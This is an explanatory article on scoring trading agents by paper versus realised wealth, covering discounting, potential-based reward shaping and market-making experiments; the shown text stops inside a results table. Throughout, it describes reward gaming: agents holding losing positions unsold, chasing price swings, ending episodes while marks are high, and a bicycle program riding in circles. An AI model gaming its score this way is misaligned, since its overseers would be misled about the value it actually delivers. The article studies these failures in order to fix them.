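# Scoring agents on paper wealth or on realised value: how rewards for unrealised gains are gamed, and what settlement at the end of an episode fixes

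## Paper gains, realised gains and four ways to score a trader

A paper gain, or unrealised gain, is a rise in the estimated value of something its owner still holds. A realised gain is one that a sale or payout has fixed. The difference matters for any agent scored on its investments, whether the agent is a person, a program that learns to trade or a language model that runs a simulated business. Scorers can count a gain when a holding rises in estimated value, when the agent sells it, or only after the agent has closed everything out. Some of these rules reward gains that later vanish, and others leave out losses that the agent has not yet realised. In both cases an agent can game the score, which here means raising it without raising the settled value it was meant to track.

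Most trading programs of this kind use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop over discrete time steps. The agent, or decision-maker, receives a representation of its environment's state and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) apply this to finance in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The environment is a market, the state includes prices and the agent's own cash and positions, and the actions are buying, selling or waiting. Their list of typical rewards begins with profit and loss.

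An episode is one complete run of the task, with a fixed beginning and end. The total reward is the sum of the episode's rewards, and learning consists of changing the agent's behaviour so that this sum rises on average. Designers often scale down later rewards with a discount factor, a number γ of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

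With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 that lies two steps ahead counts as 40.5. With γ = 1 its timing makes no difference to the sum. (Researchers in the field often call this sum the "return", which invites confusion with the return on an investment.)

A holding is anything the agent owns and could sell, and the mark is the price used to value it before a sale. The European Central Bank (2024), in its accounting guideline for the euro area's central banks, defines a realised gain or loss as the sale price minus the adjusted cost, and an unrealised one as the revalued price minus that same cost. The guideline uses the mid-market price for revaluation, halfway between what buyers bid and what sellers ask, so the mark may be a price at which nobody has offered to trade. Interactive Brokers' help page *Tax Reporting* treats "paper" and "unrealised" as synonyms.

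Marked wealth is cash plus holdings valued at the mark, minus debts. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, calls the equivalent figure for a futures account "account equity". *Model-based gym environments for limit order book trading* (2022), which presents simulated markets for training trading programs, gives the formula for a trader without separate debts as Y = X + QS, where X is cash, Q the number of units held and S the mid-price. The European Central Bank's glossary defines settlement as an act that discharges obligations by transferring funds or assets. End settlement applies this idea to a whole episode, so the agent is scored only after it has sold each holding, collected its payout or revalued it at what it would fetch.

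### Ten units at 10

Suppose an agent starts with 100 in cash and spends it all on ten units at 10 each. The price rises to 15, then falls to 8, and the episode ends. Marked wealth goes from 100 to 150 to 80. There are no trading fees, the discount factor is 1, and we assume for now that the agent can sell any quantity at the quoted price.

A reward on changes equals the change in marked wealth at each step. The agent gets +50 and then −70, a total of −20. The profit-and-loss reward in *Model-based gym environments* has this form, and its total over an episode is final marked wealth minus initial marked wealth.

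A gains-only reward counts rises in the agent's wealth and ignores falls. The agent gets +50 and then 0, so it finishes the episode with +50 even though it lost a fifth of its money. A yearly bonus on marked profits has the same flaw if the trader keeps it after a bad year.

Under a sale-by-sale reward, a gain or loss counts only when the agent chooses to sell, so an agent that never sells scores 0. End settlement forces a sale at 8, so the ten units bring in 80 and the score is −20.

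The table adds two other courses the agent could have taken along the same price path.

| Scoring rule | Holds all ten units | Sells all ten at 15 | Sells five at 15, holds five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on changes | +50 − 70 = −20 | +50 | +50 − 35 = +15 |
| Gains-only reward | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Sale-by-sale reward | 0 | +50 | +25 |
| End settlement | −20 | +50 | +15 |

All four rules give the same score to the agent that sells everything at 15. A designer who tested the rules only on episodes where the agent closed every position near its peak would find nothing wrong with any of them.

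The left-hand column shows the two basic faults. Under the gains-only reward, the agent is rewarded for a gain and then loses it, and this can happen any number of times. If the price had swung from 10 to 15 and back twice, the agent would have collected a reward of 100 while its wealth ended where it began, and each further swing would have added another 50. Training on this reward favours holdings whose prices move a lot, whether they end higher or lower.

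The sale-by-sale reward is flawed because it ignores losses until the agent sells, so an agent can avoid a penalty by keeping a losing position. It can do better still by selling what has gained and keeping the rest. In the right-hand column, an agent that does this scores +25 when it is only 15 better off. The reward also ignores real gains until the agent sells. If the price had stayed at 15, an agent that held on would still have scored 0.

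*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) uses this kind of reward, training a program on its realised profit from trading. The program is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. Episodes last at most 200 steps and stop early if the program runs out of cash or its inventory goes below zero. The paper reports stretches in which the reward sat at 0, and suggests that the model may have learned that most trades would lose money. That may be right, but an agent that held losing stock without selling it would also receive 0, so the reward curve cannot distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also compared ordinary training with training that penalised high inventory and low cash, and the penalised version earned more. Such a penalty discourages the agent from holding unsold stock, and so from leaving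 losses unbooked, but comparing realised profits does not show how much either version would have been worth after selling its remaining stock.

Published studies differ in what they count as profit. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) reviews 29 studies from 2014 to 2020. Of the thirteen studies of whole portfolios, four used the portfolio's average logarithmic return and one used the plain change in its value, both of which rise and fall with marked wealth. Among the studies of single assets, one rewarded the profit of each order and another built its reward from selling and buying prices, which is closer to scoring each sale. Several used risk-adjusted measures of profit. These differences are easy to miss when the results are all reported as trading performance.

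The European Central Bank's guideline also treats gains and losses unequally, but in nearly the opposite way to the gains-only reward. Unrealised gains must go to a separate revaluation account instead of income. Unrealised losses are charged to the profit and loss account at the end of the year to the extent that they exceed the earlier gains in that account. If the ten units stood at 15 at the end of one year and at 8 at the end of the next, a central bank would book none of the unrealised gain of 50 as income in the first year and a loss of 20 in the second. The drawback is that income doesn't reflect a good investment until the bank sells it.

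### When the mark is not the selling price

The reward on changes and end settlement give the same total in every column of the table because the example lets the agent sell at the mark. The totals differ when the sale price is below the mark. Suppose 8 is a mid-price and the best buyers bid 7.80. The reward on changes still totals −20, while a forced sale raises 78 and gives −22. For a large holding in a thin market, the gap can be much wider, since the first few units use up the best bids and the rest sell for less.

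Two recent designs for training market makers deal with this gap differently. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) reward the agent at each step with its cash flow plus the change in the value of its inventory at the mid-price, less an optional penalty for the size of the inventory. At the end of the episode, the agent closes out any inventory above a set limit with a market order, which trades immediately against standing offers, and values the rest at the mid-price. With a limit of four units, the agent in the example would have to sell six for what buyers would pay and could count the other four at 8 each. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) applies the correction at every step. Its reward is the change in "liquidation wealth", again with a penalty for inventory. Liquidation wealth is computed from quotes at which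 the agent could actually trade, which brings the mark closer to a selling price throughout the episode.

### Why designers pay before the end

End settlement avoids both faults in the table, but one late reward gives a learner very little information about which of its actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli and Ferret, 2023) defines as learning how much an action influenced an outcome, given a finite amount of experience and feedback that is often noisy and delayed. Even in the ten-unit episode, a learner can't tell from a final −20 whether the mistake was to buy at 10 or to hold at 15. The reward on changes instead gives +50 on the step after the purchase and −70 on the step in which the agent held on.

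Longer episodes make the problem much worse. Suppose an episode has 1,000 trades whose results vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5, and in one trade, one choice is worth 1 more on average than the alternative. The episode's total has a standard deviation of about 158 (5 times the square root of 1,000), so it takes about 25,000 episodes to average the noise down to the size of the effect. If the agent sees the result of that one trade separately, 25 episodes are enough.

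The same difficulty arises with language models that act over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for such models, whose episodes run from ten to more than a hundred turns. When the only reward comes at the end and training spreads it evenly across the turns, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

This is why rewards before the end of an episode are so common in finance. According to *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024), the literature focuses mainly on immediate rewards. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* splits its objective into running and final parts to get a denser learning signal. Cheridito and Weiss note that a reward made only of cash flows and the inventory penalty would reflect price movements in the held inventory only at the end.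 They add the changes in marked value to speed up learning, although those terms cancel when summed over the episode.

Early rewards help only to the extent that the mark already reflects an action's later results. Halperin and colleagues give the example of a hedge, a position taken to offset losses elsewhere, that may pay off only in a market crisis months later. Until then, a step-by-step score may show little except the hedge's cost. An agent trained on frequent rewards can quickly learn the wrong thing if the prices used in the score are poor predictors of what the holdings will eventually bring in.

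### Training rewards, prompted scores and benchmark measures

In work on trading and business agents, "score" refers to three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the training reward, and the agent does not need a description of the reward rule. If a gains-only reward is too high for volatile holdings, the agent buys them more often over thousands of episodes. Even a very simple program can end up gaming the score this way.

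A prompted score is a statement in a language model's instructions, such as "your success depends on your net worth at the end of the year". The statement doesn't change the model's parameters, so any effect depends on how the model interprets it during the episode. The model might infer that unsold stock counts towards net worth and stop trying to sell, or it might act exactly as it would have without the statement.

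A benchmark's ranking measure is the number that evaluators compute from finished episodes to compare systems. It can differ from what the agents trained on and from what their instructions contained. *DeepScalper* (2022), a framework for trading within the day, deliberately uses different rewards for training and testing. The paper reports that agents trained directly on profit and loss paid too much attention to short-term price movements, so it adds a "hindsight bonus" to the training reward, a weighted term for the profit from holding the assets over a longer period. In testing, it drops the bonus and computes profits from the original reward. This is sensible because the bonus is meant to guide learning and would distort a measurement of what the agent earned.

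Splits that nobody planned are harder to interpret. Suppose a language model that has never trained on a trading task is told to make a profit in a benchmark that ranks by marked wealth. If it finishes with a warehouse of goods that no customer wants, valued at cost, its rank will be too high. The model cannot have been responding to the ranking measure, since it neither trained on it nor read about it, so the error lies in the valuation. But if developers begin to choose between versions of the model by rank, they will keep the versions that pile up overvalued stock and discard the others, and the benchmark measure will start to work as a training reward.

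## When paper gains and losses cancel in the total reward, and when they do not

In the ten-unit example, the agent that held on received +50 and then −70 under the reward on changes. The sum matched its actual loss of 20, so the temporary gain added nothing to its total reward. By simple algebra, such a gain cancels on any price path, but only if the rule weights rises and falls equally and the fall comes before the episode ends. A discount factor prevents exact cancellation because it gives the later fall less weight than the earlier rise.

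### Without a discount factor

Let W₀ be marked wealth at the start of an episode, W₁ marked wealth after the first step, and so on up to Wₙ after the last of n steps. The reward on changes pays the new figure minus the old one at every step:

total reward = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁) = Wₙ − W₀

The step-by-step changes in wealth form a telescoping sum: every wealth figure between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If a holding rises by a million and then falls back, the agent's total reward is the same as if the price had never moved.

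Logarithmic returns telescope in the same way, since the changes in the logarithm of wealth add up to the logarithm of Wₙ/W₀. Percentage returns, however, can have a positive sum even when wealth ends where it started. If wealth rises from 100 to 150 and falls back to 100, the returns are 50% and −33.3%. An agent rewarded with their sum would earn 16.7 percentage points for a round trip that made no money, and could do so again on the next one.

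### With a discount factor

When γ is below 1, the sum becomes

total reward = (W₁ − W₀) + γ(W₂ − W₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁)

Now W₁ enters with weight 1 and leaves with weight γ, so a fraction 1 − γ of it stays in the total. The same happens to every figure in between, with smaller weights as time goes on. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = −W₀ + γⁿ⁻¹Wₙ + (1 − γ)(W₁ + γW₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Wₙ₋₁)

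The part in the last bracket rewards the agent for keeping its marked wealth high for longer, even if it never realises that wealth. With γ = 0.99, it adds 1% of current marked wealth at every step, discounted for delay. In the ten-unit example with γ = 0.9, the agent gets +50 and then 0.9 × −70 = −63, so its total is −13 although it lost 20.

The effect grows with the time between the rise and the fall. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a holding gains 100, then loses it all 100 steps later. The fall counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6, so the agent keeps a reward of about 63.4 for a gain that vanished. The later deduction would have to be about 273 to cancel the original reward in full. In effect, the agent is rewarded as if it had an interest-free loan of 100 for 100 steps and the use of the money were worth 1% a step, even though it cannot spend an unrealised gain.

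This can reverse the agent's choice between two investments. Suppose another holding stays flat for 100 steps, then gains 50 and keeps it. It scores 50 × 0.366, or about 18.3, less than a third of the score for the gain that vanished. The opposite error affects investments that lose paper value at first. If a holding's mark drops by 100 at once and rises by 150 a hundred steps later, the agent makes 50 but scores about −45. Hedges and slow projects often follow this pattern.

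The agent can gain only a limited amount from discounting. The weights on W₁ to Wₙ in the formula add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of all later marked wealth, minus the wealth at the start. A temporary gain can therefore never add more than its own height to the total, however often it recurs. But in a long episode the average depends very little on Wₙ, the final marked wealth. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, about 87% of the weight falls on the first 200 steps and 0.004% on Wₙ.

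### Rewards that keep the rises and drop the falls

The gains-only reward has no such limit. A rise counted in full and a fall counted as zero is the same as half the change plus half its absolute size. Summed over an episode without discounting, this gives

total reward = ½(Wₙ − W₀) + ½(total distance the mark has moved, up and down)

When the price swung from 10 to 15 and back twice, marked wealth went from 100 to 150 and back twice. It moved by 200 in total and ended where it started, but the agent still received a reward of 100, half the total movement. Market prices move often, so an agent can easily find swings that earn this reward.

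If the reward counts gains but ignores losses, and a position's changes in value follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average reward per step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Over 1,000 steps with σ = 5, the expected total reward is about 1,995, although the expected profit is zero. The agent will even accept an average loss in exchange for larger swings in value. A position that loses 1 a step on average, with a standard deviation of 10, earns an average reward of about 3.5 a step, while a safe holding that gains 1 every step earns a reward of 1.

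The total also depends on how often the position is marked. If a day's price movement consists of 100 independent smaller movements of equal size on average, each has a tenth of the day's standard deviation, σ. Marking the position after each one gives a total reward of 100 × 0.04σ = 4σ, ten times the reward from marking the same holding once a day.

A high-water mark partly fixes the problem. The agent gets a reward only when its marked wealth exceeds its previous high, and the reward equals the excess. The total reward is therefore the highest marked wealth of the episode minus the starting wealth. On the path above, the agent collects 50 for the first rise and nothing for the second. For the position with σ = 5 and no expected profit, the expected total over 1,000 steps falls from about 1,995 to about 123.

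But the agent still keeps its reward when the gain disappears, and after a large fall the rule encourages gambling. Suppose the agent's wealth peaked at 150 and now stands at 80, with one step left. A certain gain of 10 earns no reward because 90 is below the old peak. A bet with a 10% chance of reaching 160 and a 90% chance of losing everything has an expected reward of 1, even though it reduces wealth by 64 on average. An agent trained on this reward will learn to take the bet.

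| Marked wealth over the episode | Reward on changes, γ = 1 | Reward on changes, γ = 0.9 | Gains-only reward, γ = 1 | High-water mark, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 150, 100, 150, 100 | 0 | +9.05 | +100 | +50 |
| 100, 150, 80 | −20 | −13 | +50 | +50 |
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | +30 | +27.1 | +30 | +30 |

Only the bottom path made money. It scores best under the reward on changes and worst under both rules on the right.

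### Ending the episode while the mark is high

Even without discounting, nothing cancels the final mark in the total Wₙ − W₀, so a temporary gain drops out only if the price falls back before the episode ends. Suppose an agent holds ten units that cost 10 each, a single small trade takes place at 15, and the ordinary buyers are still bidding 10. If the scorer values the units at the last trade price and the agent can stop the episode now, its total is +50. If it had to sell first, the total would be 0.

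An agent can raise its expected total reward by choosing when to stop only if the mark is wrong in a way the agent can detect. If the next change in the price always averages zero, no stopping rule will raise the expected total in an episode of limited length. But the agent can exploit out-of-date prices, prices from a single odd trade and prices it has pushed up itself, because it can learn that they will not last.

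A fixed time limit doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent still chooses what it holds when the episode ends. If it can buy a good for 10 that the scorer values at 15, it earns a reward of 5 for each unit it buys on the last step, even if nobody would buy those units from it.

### Potential-based shaping

The same problem can arise outside finance from reward shaping, the reinforcement learning practice of adding step rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, just as a gains-only reward counts rises in wealth but not falls. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

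Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used the bicycle as a warning in their 1999 paper on reward shaping and gave the remedy there. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on that paper, reduces the case to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and every step in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can always collect more reward by arriving later.

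The remedy is to give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and to add this to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, which is the ordinary penalty for two steps.

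The name comes from physics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping to a force such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one place to another depends on the two places and not on the route. Over an episode of n steps, the added rewards sum to

γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

All the potentials between the first and the last cancel, even with a discount factor, because Φ(s′) is multiplied by γ. When the agent arrives in a state, that state's potential is added to the total with weight γ times that step's discount, and when the agent leaves one step later, the same potential is subtracted with the same weight.

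If episodes never end, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the final term shrinks to zero. This leaves only −Φ(first state), which the agent can't control. Klassen also gives the argument for a single decision. With shaping, the expected total reward from taking an action in state s is the original expected total minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so subtracting it doesn't change how those actions rank.

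Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential-based rewards are the only ones that a designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions can safely add. Any other added reward changes the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true even when the designer knows certain moves are impossible, provided the agent's actions could control which of the remaining moves it makes. A market designer can seldom claim to know how prices will respond, and so can seldom be sure that a different bonus is safe.

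### Why the final potential must be zero

Because trading episodes end, the last mark stays in the total reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states, one with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no true reward and a potential of 1,000. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ is in a state with zero potential, one step away from both. It gets 100 + 10γ for entering the good state and 1,000γ for entering the worthless one, so it prefers the worthless one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost any discount factor a designer would choose is above that. In a trading task, the worthless state could be a warehouse full of unsaleable goods marked at 1,000.

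Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last step then takes back the accumulated rewards if the potential rose during the episode, or returns the accumulated penalties if it fell. The zero applies only when the episode ends in that state, so a portfolio of ten units at 15 can have a potential of 150 halfway through one episode and zero at the end of another.

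The 2017 paper shows that it is not enough to leave out the added reward on the last step, a simpler repair that Grześ had proposed in his doctoral thesis. Without the last revaluation, the one before it never cancels, so the agent only has to raise its marked wealth one step earlier.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also covers episodes cut short by a time limit. It also works when episodes differ in length. A potential left over at the end can do further harm when several agents learn together. Grześ describes a two-agent game with payoffs of +10, +9 and −10, in which no pair of sensible strategies leads to −10. If that outcome has a large enough final potential, it becomes a Nash equilibrium for both agents to go there, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

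Existing designs for trading programs do not always meet the condition. The market maker in Cheridito and Weiss's design, for example, can finish an episode holding a few units valued at the mid-price, so its total reward includes an unrealised gain or loss. Their limit on inventory keeps the possible error small.

### Step rewards from marks and a final payment in cash

These results give a way to reward an agent frequently without paying it for paper gains. Let the potential of a state be its marked wealth, and set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. At every step, the agent receives

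γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

On the last step, it also receives C, the cash left after it has sold or otherwise settled everything and paid its debts. The final payment comes with a discount of γⁿ⁻¹, so the sum for the whole episode is

total reward = γⁿ⁻¹C − Φ(first state)

Every mark after the first cancels out of the total reward, so the total depends only on settled cash and the starting position. This holds even if the scorer used stale prices or prices that the agent's own orders had moved.

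Suppose again that the agent buys ten units at 10, the price rises to 15, and the best buyers then bid 7.80. With γ = 1, the agent gets +50 on the first step. On the last step, it gets 78 in settled cash minus the previous potential of 150, or −72. The total is −22, the same as under end settlement. With γ = 0.9, the first step gives 0.9 × 150 − 100 = 35, and the last step again gives −72, which is discounted to −64.8. The total is −29.8, which equals 0.9 × 78 − 100.

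The γ is easy to leave out because the plain reward on changes looks equivalent. For a task that never ends, Grześ shows that with γ below 1 a plain difference of potentials is safe only if it happens to suit that task's probabilities. With marked wealth as the potential, the version with γ equals the plain reward minus (1 − γ) times the new marked wealth at every step. If γ = 0.99 and a gain of 100 lasts 100 steps, the agent under this version gets 99 on the step when the price rises, loses 1 on each of the next 99 steps, and loses 100 when the price falls. After discounting, these amounts sum to exactly zero, whereas the plain reward leaves 63.4.

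Discounting causes another problem if the agent decides when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, ending with 100 now beats ending with 150 a hundred steps later, because the later reward is worth only about 55 now. The agent would therefore stop at once and never trade. Rewarding the agent with the profit, C − W₀, instead of C removes this incentive but gives it a reason to put off losses, because a loss of 20 counts as −20 now but only about −7 if it comes a hundred steps later. Fixing the episode length or setting γ = 1 removes both incentives.

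In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to curiosity bonuses, which can leave an agent watching a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one. They observe that almost any bonus already has the form of a difference of potentials at every step but the last, so only the last step needs correcting. For the gains-only reward on the path 100, 150, 100, 150, 100, the correction would subtract the entire accumulated reward of 100 at the end. In tests in two small simulated environments, the method prevented the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training.

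### Rewarding a useful stage as if it were the goal

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for entering a promising state and penalises it for leaving. Rewarding the agent for every step it spends there instead can produce a much worse result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using a three-state task that never ends, where the aim is to maximise average reward per step.

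The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step there, it has a small probability ε of moving to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From the intermediate state, it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

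Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 5 per step for being in the intermediate state, since an agent has to go through it to reach the goal. A full round earns 105 under the new reward, or about 1.03 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent never leaves. Under the true reward, it loses 1 per step, the worst possible result in this task.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward from its value, which is the future reward an agent acting well can expect from that state. They consider rewards that mix the two, with weight 1 − β on the true reward and β on the value. For any fixed positive β, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward never leaves the intermediate state once M is large enough and ε small enough. They prove this only for the three-state task, but they expect similar failures wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a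 promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They concede that rewards in real systems are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind.

An unsold holding with a large paper gain fits this description well. Its value comes from a sale that may follow, which can happen only once and which the agent can delay for as long as it likes. An agent rewarded for the same unrealised profit again at every step would have a strong reason never to sell. The reward on changes has a weaker form of this error when γ is below 1. It equals the harmless potential-based reward plus (1 − γ) times marked wealth, and this second term rewards the agent just for being in a state with a high mark.

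The error can also arise without a designer choosing a bonus. One common method learns a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when choosing between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. A trader asked to compare two portfolios would probably judge their prospects too.

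The paper cites a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ended the game. The trained program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it received reward for being close to success and would have stopped receiving it once it succeeded.

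### What finite training finds

The theorem on potential-based shaping concerns which policies are best, and doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one in the time available. Many learners keep a table or network of Q-values, which are running estimates of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on such a learner's updates as raising its initial Q-values by the potentials. Using marked wealth as the potential is thus like adding each portfolio's marked value to the agent's initial estimates. The agent then has less to learn if the marks are good forecasts of settled cash, but has to correct those estimates through experience if the marks are bad.

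Müller and Kudenko show how much the starting Q-values can matter. They trained a program to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward only at the goal. They used the ideal potential, the true value of each square. The true reward plus the added reward is then always zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. Even so, when all the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the program had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. It learned quickly from a starting value of 0, although its performance took longer to settle, and a starting value of 0.01 removed that delay.

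The size of the potential matters too. Because the new marked wealth is discounted before the old is subtracted, a small profit can earn a negative reward. With γ = 0.99 and marked wealth of 10,000, an agent that gains 50 in one step receives 0.99 × 10,050 − 10,000 = −50.5. It would have to gain more than 101 in one step to receive a positive reward. The best policy is unaffected, but early in training the agent may give up actions that make money. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to every potential except the final zero. A trading scorer could subtract the starting wealth, so that a first gain of 50 earns 49.5. The agent would then receive roughly its whole wealth in a single reward when the episode ends, so an agent that can end episodes might at first end them too soon. Müller and Kudenko also warn of this side effect.

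The practical benefit of potential-based shaping varies between tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot and found that the robot learned only slightly faster with it. Potential-based shaping was easier to tune, however, because it was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards.

Training software can also undo the cancellation. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee is for potentials that stay fixed during training, and lists reward normalisation among the common techniques that require checking it again. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and +1, a holding that rises by 1 a step for 100 steps and then loses 100 in one step earns a total of +99 instead of 0. The agent is then learning from something close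 to a gains-only reward, even if the designer wrote a correct reward on changes in value.

When only reaching a goal is rewarded, setting the final potential to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same total reward, however close the agent came. To avoid this, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, keep the misleading final potential and train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions during training. The second learns only from the true rewards, and they use its policy afterwards. In a trading task, the first learner could be rewarded on marks, and the second, whose policy will do the trading, on settled cash.

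## Bitcoin market-making programs trained on seven definitions of profit

A reward's formula shows which behaviour would score well, but a program in training may never find it. Two experiments, from 2018 and 2020, trained market-making programs on several definitions of profit and compared how they traded. Both used models that are small by today's standards, and newer studies fill some of the gaps.

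### A market maker that speculated with its stock

Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, reconstructed the order books of ten European-listed shares from eight months of data and trained a program to quote prices in them. At each decision, the program picked one of nine pairs of buying and selling prices or unloaded its stock with a market order. It could own or owe up to 10,000 units of a share. The basic reward for each step was

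reward = trading margin + inventory × change in mid-price

The trading margin is the gap between the program's trade prices and the mid-price. If the program buys a unit at 9.90 when the mid-price is 10, the margin is 0.10. If it still holds the unit when the mid-price drops to 9.50, the second term subtracts 0.50. The two terms add up to the change in marked wealth, so this is a reward on changes.

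A market maker normally keeps its inventory small. The program trained on this reward regularly held large positions, and its results depended on where prices went. In HSBC shares it lost money on average over the test days, and the standard deviation of its daily result was more than twelve times the average loss.

Temporary paper gains don't explain this, because they cancel in the total except for what discounting leaves behind. Spooner and Savani suggest that changes in the value of the inventory were so much larger than the margin that the program struggled to learn from the margin at all. Their remedy, asymmetric damping, credits only part of each favourable revaluation:

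reward = basic reward − max(0, η × inventory × change in mid-price)

The damping factor η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.6, the reward counts 40% of each rise in value and all of each fall. If the program held ten units while the price went from 10 to 15 to 8, it would get +20 and then −70, a total of −50, although the units lost only 20 in value.

Damping has the opposite effect to the gains-only reward, because price swings now lower the agent's average reward. For a position with no expected profit, damping subtracts η times the 0.4σ per step that the gains-only reward would give, or 0.24σ with η = 0.6. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for holding a position, which rises with the share's volatility.

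The tests support this. With η = 0.6, the standard deviation of daily results fell in all ten shares, compared with the same learning method on the basic reward. Average profit rose in five shares and fell in the other five. Spooner and Savani also tried damping gains and losses equally, which made results more variable in nine of the ten shares. In HSBC shares, the program began to move from large positions to small ones at a damping factor between 0.05 and 0.1.

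Their final program combined asymmetric damping with a richer description of the market. It held 104 units of HSBC on average, compared with 2,678 for a program that always quoted at a fixed distance from the mid-price. It made money on seven shares, broke even on one and lost on two. But the damped rewards no longer add up to profit, and a program that could predict prices well would learn to pass up some profitable positions.

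### Seven rewards in one month of Bitcoin trading

In *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making*, Sadighian (2020) adapted this damping and compared it with six other rewards on a Bitcoin contract traded on the BitMEX exchange. The programs trained on eight days, from 27 December 2019 to 3 January 2020, and the test covered 30 days up to 3 February. They could hold up to ten orders of equal size. A limit order, which waits in the order book at a stated price, earned a 0.025% rebate when someone traded against it. A market order cost a 0.075% fee, plus a small allowance for its effect on the price. The programs had to close every position at the end of each day.

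Four of the rewards show the main differences. The simulator measured price changes and realised gains as percentages and deducted fees from realised gains.

- Unrealised: inventory × change in mid-price
- Mixed: inventory × change in mid-price + gain realised in this step
- Damped: min(0, 0.35 × inventory × change in mid-price) + gain realised in this step + half the spread for each filled order
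- Sale-by-sale: total realised profit now − total realised profit one step ago

This version of damping reduces unrealised gains more than Spooner and Savani's does, by leaving them out entirely, but it counts only 35% of unrealised losses. A fifth reward, the capped version, drops the half-spread bonus and counts realised gains only up to 0.15% per step. The trade-completion reward gives +1 for a realised gain of at least 0.15% and −1 for a realised loss of at least 0.075%, and otherwise equals the realised gain or loss. The last reward is a differential Sharpe ratio, a step-by-step measure of average profit relative to its variability, which Sadighian calculated from the unrealised reward.

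He trained each reward with every combination of two learning algorithms (A2C and PPO), six sets of market information and two clocks, which makes 24 runs per reward and 168 in all. On the time clock, the program made a decision every five seconds, or about 17,000 a day. On the price clock, it made one whenever the mid-price had moved by 0.01%, or about 5,000 a day. The averages below come from the individual results in his tables.

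| Reward | Profitable runs out of 24 | Average result, time clock | Average result, price clock | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealised | 0 | −26.4% | −26.5% | −0.91% |
| Mixed | 7 | −10.2% | −10.5% | +11.04% |
| Damped | 2 | −13.4% | −11.0% | +8.28% |
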